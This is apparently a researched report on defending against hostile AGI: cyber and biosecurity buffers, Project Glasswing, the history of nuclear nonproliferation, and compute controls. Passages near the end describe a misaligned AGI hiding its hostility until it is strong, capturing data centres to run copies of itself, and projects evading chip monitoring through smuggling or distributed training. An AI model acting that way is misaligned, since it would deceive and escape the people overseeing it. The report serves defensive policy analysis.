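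Tyre offers two possible explanations for the historical pattern, though he remains uncertain. One is that most attackers want to take something from their victims, so they avoid total destruction. Russia, for example, had the nuclear weapons to annihilate Ukraine if that had been all it wanted. The other is that people may remember mainly the balanced conflicts, because hopelessly one-sided ones end quickly or never start.

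The doubt about single fronts seems more serious. Adverse selection is fatal only if success on one front gives the attacker everything it needs. If a hostile AI needs several victories in a row, defenders have several chances to stop it. An AI that broke into most of the world's computers would still face armies and police. An AI that killed most people with a disease might lose the workers who run its power stations, unless it already had robots to replace them.

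### Buying time to adapt

Defenders can use the time before dangerous capabilities spread to prepare. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish changing the AI from changing the world around it. Developers change the AI when they train it to refuse harmful requests or restrict who can use it. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to work less well as more people become able to build such systems, so they recommend also reducing the harm that a given capability does once it has spread.

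They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access to secret files. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details (avoidance). It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff and letting very few people open the files (defence). It can also limit the damage from a successful theft by keeping some false documents among the real ones (remedy).

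In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, adds a timetable to this idea. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

She says that forecasting a capability and delaying its open release can both lengthen this period. If a capability first appears in January and anyone can download it in July, defenders have six months to prepare. If they forecast it the previous October, they have nine months, and if developers also delay open release until September, they have eleven. A defence that takes eight months to build would be late in the first case but ready in the other two.

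Toner supports such limited delays but not attempts to keep a capability from everyone permanently. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Dangerous AI similarly gets easier to build and run.

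Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more critical of nonproliferation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that it creates single points of failure. A society that relies on keeping a model secret has little else to protect it once somebody leaks the weights. They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They would put the main defences where attacks arrive, because harmful and harmless requests to a model often look the same. A request for a persuasive email could be for marketing or fraud, but an email filter or a secure browser can still stop the fraud.

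Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, cites the history of the internet as evidence. It notes that for years automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding some software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who could test their own systems more thoroughly than outsiders could. The transition was still painful, and for a time fifteen-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline.

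One weakness of resilience is that many different people have to do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is poor at the necessary legislation, funding and coordination between agencies. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because the president can sometimes do it alone and the companies bear most of the burden. Bernardi and colleagues recall that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Societies would have to act much faster to be ready within a buffer of months.

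### Cyber security: finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Defenders had an unusually clear chance to use such a buffer in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations responsible for important software early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also promised $100 million in credits for using the model. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

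By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox. Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. It was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before disclosure, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

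Companies can fix flaws faster in their own code. In three weeks, customers using a publicly available Anthropic model fixed more than 2,100, largely because they didn't have to wait for a volunteer.

By October the total was much higher. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic had found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that developers had released only about 9,300 patches, and that the partners' data came from just 33 organisations. Even if every patch had fixed a serious flaw, developers would need about 21 months at that pace to fix all 33,000.

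A separate public register of Anthropic's open-source findings looks worse. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings and only 217 recorded fixes, 15 of them since September. But most of the findings had never reached a maintainer. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports from the same analysis that maintainers had received about 5,100 distinct flaws and fixed roughly 4% of them. The true share may be higher, since Anthropic says maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

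Many reports also waste maintainers' time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe a vulnerability. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that of eight published flaws Mythos had rated critical, only one kept that rating after outsiders checked it. A model that reads only the source code can't easily determine how people have set up the program or who has access to it.

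The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details needed to check its claims. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, knows of attackers using only two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery it attributes to Anthropic. So far the backlog hasn't led to a wave of attacks through these flaws, but many of Anthropic's other findings remain unpublished, and attackers may soon be able to find those flaws without Anthropic's help.

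The AI Security Institute measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for open models on cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open models would match it between August and November 2026, when most of the known flaws still had no patch. Anthropic had warned in May that many companies would soon have comparable models.

Early access therefore gave defenders an advantage, but they used it mostly to find flaws. A similar programme would protect more systems if it paid for people to check reports and write patches. It would also have to reach users such as hospitals, which are protected only once they install the patches. Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing "important but insufficient" and want the same help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

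### Biology: an outbreak measured in days

In biology, some defences work before an outbreak and others only after it starts. The earliest is screening orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers refuse dangerous ones. A supplier can check an order quickly, but getting every supplier to do so takes laws and international agreements, and a single one that doesn't comply leaves a gap. Narayanan and Kapoor also propose tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for weaknesses in the controls. These measures help whether or not attackers use AI.

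Once a disease is spreading, defenders have to compete with exponential growth. If cases double every five days, 100 cases become a million in about 66 days. Regulators first authorised a tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments have since supported a goal of having a vaccine within 100 days in the next pandemic. But at that rate of doubling, an outbreak grows about a million-fold in 100 days, so even a vaccine that met this goal would arrive too late for most people unless something else slowed the spread first.

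Masks, ventilation and isolation could slow an outbreak. If they lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, 100 cases would grow to only 3,200 in 100 days. Early detection also helps. If cases double every five days, detecting the disease at 100 cases instead of 10,000 gives about 33 more days to respond.

By this calculation, defences work better if they are already in place when the outbreak starts. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for disease, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She presents these as a sketch, since she isn't a biosecurity expert. AI could make it possible to design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, make billions of doses and deliver them.

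Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that could help novices create known pathogens. The trial found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 chatbots, so defenders may have had somewhat more time than she feared. They would need much of that time, because building vaccine factories and improving ventilation across a country can take years.

### Power grids, hospitals and weapons

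A hostile AI could also try to disable the systems that keep people alive, or turn existing weapons against them. Much of the protection is conventional engineering. Bernardi and colleagues recommend backup power for hospitals, spare capacity in essential networks, and regular drills for restarting the electricity grid after an attack. The same approach applies to water, food distribution and communications. Operators could keep manual controls and offline copies of important software, so that an intruder in the network couldn't shut everything down at once.

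Another reason to protect data centres and automated factories is that an AI that captured them could run more copies of itself or build machines. Their owners would need to be able to detect an intruder and cut the power. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds faster physical response teams and defences against drones.

Bernardi and colleagues mention a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2023 to prevent AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. Such a rule would stop a government from letting AI make the launch decision, but a hostile AI could still feed false warnings to the person who does. Seth Herd, who wrote the many-owner scenario discussed earlier, considers existing nuclear arsenals the biggest danger to guard against.

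Some of this work has started. CNA reports that since October 2026, Anthropic has offered its least restricted models to a small group of organisations authorised to test safety-critical systems, such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Tests can reveal a dangerous weakness within days, but replacing the equipment that contains it may take years, because utilities use machines that last for decades and can't easily turn them off.

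The table compares the three fields. Its last column follows the estimates in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, which describes them as speculative.

| Field | Defences possible within months | Defences likely to take years | Who has the advantage now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Patches for well-funded software | Replacement of old systems in hospitals and utilities | Attackers, moderately |
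| Biology | Stockpiles of masks, wider screening of DNA orders | Vaccine factories, better ventilation | Attackers, strongly |
| Physical and military | Backup generators, drills, rules on weapons launch | Spare grid equipment, nationwide protection against drones | Depends on the situation |

A buffer of 4 to 7 months is long enough for most of the measures in the second column but far too short for those in the third. Defenders would have to start that slower work years before the capability appears, based on a forecast that may be wrong. Many of these measures would be worth paying for even if the forecast were wrong, because they would also help when storms cut power to hospitals or natural diseases cause pandemics.

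### Would the defences work against an AGI?

Most of these proposals assume human attackers with better tools. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and expect the defences that limit misuse to protect against it too. But they acknowledge that some ways of building resilience, such as releasing open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Most of the others they propose, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections, don't have this drawback.

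How well a defence works against an AGI depends partly on whether it has to outwit the attacker. An email filter does, because it looks for signs of fraud that a cleverer fraudster might avoid. A hospital generator doesn't, and it keeps running however intelligent the attacker is, provided nobody can reach its controls. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw, and then even a highly intelligent attacker won't find one. But a proof covers only the properties the programmers thought to specify, and an attacker can still trick the people who operate the program into giving it access.

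AI defenders about as capable as the attacker could help with defences that depend on intelligence. But they would need access to many important systems, so a misaligned defender would be especially dangerous.

In a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Herd calls such defences a stopgap. He thinks they would work against an AGI but not against a superintelligence that can plan and invent far better than people, and he expects them to add months to years of safety. Two extra years might be enough to finish an alignment method or negotiate a treaty, but people still could not tolerate unsafe projects indefinitely.

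Even good defences on every front wouldn't necessarily stop a patient AI. Tyre expects it would then earn money, develop better products or speed up its own research, perhaps for years, and attack only once it had more resources and more intelligence. Defenders would at least have much longer to notice and respond.

### Does each new generation reopen the question?

Tyre's last objection is that no defence stays good enough. The balance between attack and defence has shifted with technology throughout history. Armoured knights dominated battlefields until longbows and firearms made them vulnerable. He thinks that even if the balance happened to favour defenders when the first scientifically capable AIs arrived, the next generation might discover new weapons within months that could shift it again.

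If each generation of AI systems had a 10% chance of finding a cheap attack that nobody could defend against, the chance that at least one would do so would reach 52% after seven generations, or three and a half years if a new generation arrived every six months. The 10% is arbitrary, but a small risk that recurs with each generation eventually adds up to a large one unless it shrinks.

Mozilla's experience gives some early evidence on whether better models will keep finding more flaws. It found 271 flaws with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. The earlier search had evidently left many flaws that a better model could find. But Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, and comparing two models can't reveal a long-term trend.

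New generations of AI also help defenders. Tyre himself describes a recurring pattern in which a new weapon dominates until somebody invents a countermeasure, as when navies answered cannons with armoured ships and submarines with convoys. Those defenders survived long enough to respond, but defenders against an AGI might not, so they would need the countermeasure before the attack. That is possible only if the most advanced AI of each generation is aligned, its owner shares what it finds, and people can build the defence before followers catch up.

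One reader of Tyre's analysis proposed intervening later than supporters of a pivotal act would. Defenders would wait until an AGI showed that it was hostile, then stop it before it had gathered enough resources to do much harm. The defences would have to hold only until somebody could shut the AGI down, and careful projects could continue undisturbed. But this works only if the AGI reveals its hostility while it is still weak, and an AGI that understood the plan would have good reason to behave well until it was strong.

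## Why did far fewer states build nuclear weapons than was predicted?

Defences may never be complete, but nuclear weapons show that a dangerous technology can spread much more slowly than governments fear. In *The President's News Conference* of March 1963, US President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought it possible that a president in the 1970s would face 15, 20 or even 25.

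By the end of 1975, six states had nuclear weapons and India had tested a device. Nine states have them now, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*. Kennedy's figures implied about one new nuclear state a year, but only about one a decade has emerged since 1963.

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he qualified his warning with "unless we are successful". The forecast may have failed partly because governments acted on it. If so, there is some reason to hope that deliberate policy could slow the spread of AGI. But if most states didn't want the bomb, there is much less reason for hope, because many companies and governments clearly do want AGI.

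### What officials expected

Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces Kennedy's warning to a secret memo from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara thought that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, for a total of twelve. He wrote that many others could follow soon afterwards because the cost might fall by a factor of 2 to 5.

In June 1963 the American intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). It also lists eight countries that could build nuclear weapons within a decade, but only six of them were on McNamara's list. The times in the table come from this estimate.

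| Country | Who named it | Time from decision to first test | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | both | programme already under way | tested in 1964 |
| Israel | both | 2–3 years | built weapons, never officially confirmed |
| India | both | 4–5 years | tested in 1974, openly armed since 1998 |
| Sweden | both | 2–3 years | researched weapons, then stopped |
| West Germany | both | 4–5 years | no weapons |
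| Japan | both | 5–6 years | no weapons |
| Canada | agencies | 1–2 years | no weapons |
| Italy | agencies | 5–6 years | no weapons |
| South Africa | McNamara | not estimated | built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| Australia | McNamara | not estimated | no weapons |

Canada could have tested a bomb sooner than any other country that had not yet started, but never tried. Pakistan and North Korea, which did build weapons, were on neither list. Lavoy observes that analysts in the 1960s worried about advanced industrial countries, but by 1985 they saw the danger only in developing ones. They had paid too much attention to which countries could build a bomb and too little to which would want one badly enough to do it.

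The agencies were less pessimistic than Kennedy. According to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), they did not expect widespread proliferation within ten years. They thought politics would matter more than wealth or technical skill, and that only "time and self-imposed restraints" kept candidates other than China and Israel from a weapon. Documents published by the Wilson Center show that six years earlier, the State Department had correctly expected a French bomb but wrongly expected Swedish and West German ones.

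*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 states that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one (16 in another summary of the paper) and 10 that acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa, one of the 10, is the only state to have dismantled its whole arsenal. On these figures, 14 states stopped before launching a programme, and 7 launched one but stopped or had not yet succeeded. More than a dozen countries were considering or pursuing nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, and almost all of them gave up.

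### Knowledge was not the barrier

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without any secret information. Robert Selden joined them the next year, and Pipkorn later left. In this "Nth Country Experiment", the physicists could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody would give anything away through a facial expression (National Security Archive, 2025).

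After three person-years of work, Dobson and his colleagues had a design that the laboratory considered credible. James Frank, who edited the project's report, told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. They were less experienced than the Manhattan Project's scientists, but unlike them, they knew that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published science to draw on.

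The experiment doesn't show that anyone with access to public information could do the same. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and could use the laboratory's computers. He also thought weapons work depends on understanding that is hard to pass on in documents.

They also designed the bomb only on paper. A post on a nuclear history blog, *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), stresses how much harder it would have been to produce the material, make the parts and assemble them without getting killed. The experiment's own estimate attributed most of the cost to the plutonium. It put the necessary plants at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff.

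### Why capable states held back

Scarce material therefore stopped many groups that could have worked out a design. Bostrom's "easy nukes" are frightening because they would remove this obstacle. But scarcity can't explain why Canada built no weapons. In 1963 it had three reactors that produced significant amounts of plutonium, and it mined more uranium than any other Western country except the United States. The Canadian public and all the country's political parties opposed a weapons programme.

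Money was not much of an obstacle for an industrial country either. The CIA estimated that a minimal programme would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first explosion. West Germany had already spent roughly $385 million on civilian nuclear work.

American protection explains more about West Germany and Japan. CIA analysts predicted that German interest in a bomb would rise if Germans began to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. The analysts expected Japan to keep relying on American protection even after a Chinese test. A protector can also press the states it protects to abandon weapons work, as the United States did with South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. But Britain and France built nuclear weapons even though they belonged to NATO, and neutral Sweden gave up the idea without a formal guarantee.

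In a 1996 article, the political scientist Scott Sagan distinguished three models of why states build or renounce the bomb:

- **Security.** A state builds nuclear weapons if it faces a serious threat that it can't meet in another way.
- **Domestic politics.** Scientists, officers or politicians push for a bomb because it serves their own interests, and opponents at home may stop them.
- **Norms.** Leaders build a bomb if it symbolises a modern and important state, and renounce it if it would make their country an outcast.

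Pakistan fits the security model, since it lost a war to India in 1971 and India later tested a nuclear device. Domestic politics helps explain Japan's restraint. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*, American analysts cited political opposition within Japan as one reason it was unlikely to build a bomb.

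Norms can encourage states to have nuclear weapons or discourage them. The CIA thought France's nuclear force was meant mainly to raise French prestige. Thirty years later, Ukraine could improve its standing by giving up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Sagan used both cases to argue that the meaning of nuclear weapons had changed in between.

Several models can fit the same country, so it's hard to say how much each explains. In Sweden, for example, the government repeatedly put off a decision, the public was turning against nuclear weapons, and the CIA expected the outcome to depend largely on how many other states got the bomb. In a 1985 assessment that Lavoy quotes, analysts concluded that the incentives to build nuclear weapons had been weaker than people once thought. Lavoy gives more credit to American policy, which made nonproliferation a priority in the later 1960s.

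Most countries abstained from building nuclear weapons even though the United States and the Soviet Union continued their arms race and the world's arsenals grew to more than 60,000 warheads by 1986. In 1965 the US government's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation had thought, plausibly but wrongly, that other countries were unlikely to abstain indefinitely if the arms race continued.

### Why determined states often failed

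Governments that wanted a bomb but lacked an industrial base had trouble getting the material for one. CIA analysts considered Egypt strongly motivated but too poorly equipped to build a weapon on its own for at least ten years. President Nasser asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons, and both refused.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans adds that many programmes failed because their leaders ran them badly. In 2012 he counted seven programmes that began before 1970. All of them succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. In states with weak institutions, he argues, leaders bullied their scientists, set impossible deadlines and rewarded loyalty over competence.

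His numbers also fit other explanations. The later programmes were mostly in poorer countries, and they had to get around export controls that the earlier ones hadn't faced. But poor management helps explain why even countries that could buy foreign equipment often made little use of it.

### Treaties, inspections and suppliers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear states promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty now has 191 parties.

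The treaty's effect on restraint is hard to measure, because countries that didn't want a bomb had little reason not to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. Iraq and Libya pursued weapons as members, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. The treaty may still have made restraint last longer, by reassuring neighbours and helping domestic opponents of the bomb. The CIA had expected a nonproliferation agreement to strengthen such opponents and even to inhibit some countries that refused to sign.

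Inspections proved less reliable than American analysts had hoped. In 1966 they thought inspectors would probably detect any significant diversion of nuclear material. India then tested a device in 1974 using facilities that were supposed to be for peaceful use. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate what they would sell.

Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear technology makes weapons more likely. *Spreading Temptation* (2009), an analysis of more than 2,000 cooperation agreements, finds that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. Such programmes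 give a country useful skills, but they also make a secret weapons project easier to detect and sanctions more painful. The two results may be compatible, since a country can receive assistance without having a nuclear energy programme.

The smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan shows how badly supplier controls could fail. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a company involved in uranium enrichment. He took designs home and helped Pakistan build its bomb. From the late 1980s his network sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using workshops and trading companies in several countries. Libya also received a weapon design. The network operated for well over a decade before investigators seized a shipment bound for Libya in 2003.

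Libya, however, never got close to a bomb. It had bought designs and thousands of parts but lacked the skilled people to turn them into a working enrichment plant, and it gave up the programme that December. North Korea, which had capable engineers and its own supply of plutonium, did build weapons. Buying stolen technology saved time, but a state still needed an industrial organisation to use it.

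### The nuclear regime under strain

The system that limited proliferation is now in trouble. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in February 2026 it and Israel went to war with Iran. President Trump said the war was meant to keep Iran from developing a nuclear weapon. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025. Inspectors may know less about Iran's programme than they did before the attacks.

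That conference, which reviewed the NPT, ended in May 2026 without an agreed text. It was the third failure in a row, and members last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Negotiators had already removed from the draft concerns about North Korea's programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February.

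Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to the dispute over Iran and thinks such conferences shouldn't focus on regional issues. But six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found broader divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

The treaty remains in force even though the conferences of 2015 and 2022 failed to agree on a text, and no new country acquired nuclear weapons after either one. The loss of inspections in Iran is more serious than those failures. Other governments may also notice that Iran, which had no bomb, was attacked, while North Korea, which has several, was not.

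### Would the same restraints hold for AGI?

The table compares the two technologies on the features that matter most for the explanations above.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or enriched uranium for every bomb | Advanced chips, reusable for many models |
| Copying | Each new bomb needs more material | Copying a finished model costs almost nothing |
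| Visibility | Plants and tests are hard to hide | Large data centres are visible, copied models are not |
| Commercial value | None in the bomb itself | Enormous |
| Private builders | None known to have succeeded | Companies lead the field |
| Cost | Expected in 1963 to fall 2- to 5-fold | Assumed here to fall 4.2-fold each year |
| One failure | Survivable so far | Possibly fatal to everyone |

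Control of a scarce input carries over best to AGI while training still takes a huge number of chips. Even then, the cost falls much faster than it did for nuclear weapons. At the rate in the table, the price of training drops by McNamara's factor of 2 in about six months and by his factor of 5 in about 13 months. Controls on training also don't stop people from using a finished model that leaks. Libya had no bomb after years of buying equipment, whereas anyone with suitable hardware could use Meta's first Llama model as soon as its weights leaked.

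Inspections would have the same weakness. Inspectors can check large, declared data centres, much as nuclear inspectors can check a declared reactor, but they would probably miss a copied model running on ordinary servers.

Bad management might even make AGI more dangerous. A government that runs a bomb project badly usually gets no bomb, but a badly run AI project that starts from a copied model may still produce a powerful system and neglect only the work that would have made it safe.

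The most important explanation of nuclear restraint is that many states capable of building a bomb saw little reason to. This explanation applies less well to AGI because AGI would be commercially valuable. Canada could renounce nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but with AGI, the system that makes money may also be the dangerous one. In a little over two years after OpenAI first trained a model using more than 10^25 operations, eleven other developers did the same, which suggests that companies able to build such models usually want to.

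But commercial dependence can also give governments leverage, as Miller found for nuclear energy. Countries and companies that rely on foreign chips and AI services have a lot to lose from sanctions, and governments have more power over a company on their own territory than over a foreign state.

A leading AI power could offer smaller states a similar security guarantee, promising protection and dependable access to its AI systems if they agreed not to build their own. They would have to trust the offer, as West Germans had to trust the American guarantee. The United States made such trust harder in June 2026, when it temporarily stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners.

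Norms are harder to predict. Leading in AI brings prestige today, as having the bomb did for France in the 1960s, but that could change. CIA analysts expected that a serious nuclear accident would make governments considering the bomb hesitate. A frightening AI accident might have a similar effect, if people survived it and agreed on the cause.

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and unaligned AGI is that the world can survive a failure to stop a nuclear programme. A bomb destroys nothing until somebody uses it, so each time nonproliferation has failed, there has still been a chance to prevent the bomb's use. That chance has mattered, because nuclear weapons have come close to being used more than a dozen times since 1945. Switching on an unaligned AGI of the kind Yudkowsky fears could be enough to cause the catastrophe. By Hymans's count, three of the ten nuclear programmes that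 began after 1970 succeeded, and if careless AGI projects succeeded at the same rate, one success could be enough to kill everyone.

The American response to China's bomb shows how much this difference matters. Officials under Kennedy and Johnson discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities, including jointly with the Soviet Union, which rejected the idea. The American officials lacked good intelligence, feared escalation, and doubted that a Chinese bomb would matter enough to justify the risk. Johnson's senior advisers expected to be able to live with a Chinese bomb, so in September 1964 they decided they would rather let China test one than launch an unprovoked attack. China carried out its first test a month later.

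## Can compute controls and treaties hold as training costs fall?

Most plans for stopping unsafe AGI projects try to control compute, because advanced chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium in nuclear weapons programs. But the compute needed to reach any given capability keeps falling.

### Why compute is the usual point of control

Anyone can copy an algorithm, but very few factories can make advanced chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI trace the supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the main processors in them, mostly with a process that probably only two or three plants support. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and two or three companies dominate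 the market for the fast memory used in AI chips. A government that wanted to count new chips would therefore have only a few places to monitor.

Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide while they run. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find data centres of that size, and probably ones a tenth as large. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

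Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the developers who spend most on compute can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

### How a fixed limit erodes

Suppose governments ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and a dangerous capability takes 10^27 operations today. The limit then has a safety margin of 1,000. If better methods divide the compute needed by a each year, the capability fits under the limit after t years, where

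t = log(10^27 ÷ 10^24) ÷ log(a)

The table uses three of the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress. Its last two columns show how far governments would have to lower the limit in five years to keep the same margin, and how long a single H100, running at about 10^15 operations a second, would need to reach the lowered limit.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until the capability fits under 10^24 | Limit needed after five years | Time for one H100 to reach it |
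|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 4 × 10^21 | 48 days |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 1 × 10^20 | 36 hours |
| 16 times | 2.5 | 1 × 10^18 | 16 minutes |

Governments could keep lowering the limit on training compute, but they would eventually have to inspect ordinary computers. They could also restrict the research that makes training more efficient. If they do neither, the limit will delay unsafe projects by only a few years.

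Cheaper chips don't affect this calculation, because a limit counted in operations stays the same when each operation costs less. But they do help anyone trying to break the limit in secret. A secret project depends on how many chips it can hide. With 1,000 H100s, it would need about 32 years to complete 10^27 operations. If training efficiency triples every year, then after three years the same chips could produce the same capability in 14 months.

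### Chips that nobody counts

Inspectors can enforce a compute limit only if they know where the chips are. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose that knowledge. Barnett helped write MIRI's agreement, so his paper isn't independent support for it.

Smuggled chips may leave no formal sales records. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips or refuse to let rivals inspect their military data centres. Even a small percentage of missing chips could be dangerous. If inspectors accounted for 99% of ten million H100s, the other 100,000 could complete 10^27 operations in about four months.

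A project could also spread one training run over many small sites. Chips that train a model together normally have to be close to one another because they exchange so much data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, and that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the best models, which are far larger. Mueller, a critic discussed in the study, argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. According to the study, if distributed training keeps improving, inspectors could within a decade lose the ability to detect large training runs.

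Barnett suggests that governments could respond by capping the memory of unregistered clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for traffic that resembles distributed training. Competent adversaries might be able to disguise that traffic.

Limits on training also lose much of their value once somebody has trained a dangerous model, since it may take only a few chips to run. A government that deleted such a model would find it very hard to prove to its rivals that no copies remained. Barnett considers the creation of a dangerous model and progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments could recover from a failure of chip monitoring. Controls would therefore be much easier to impose before the first dangerous model exists.

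### US export controls on China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800. As *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains, these were basically the A100 and H100 with slower connections to other chips, though the H800 was also slower at high-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The department banned exports of both chips to China in October 2023 and added restrictions on memory in 2024.

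Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of model weights. In April the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and in May it said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It let H20 sales resume that summer, and in December Trump agreed to licensed sales of the much more capable H200. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip China could buy.

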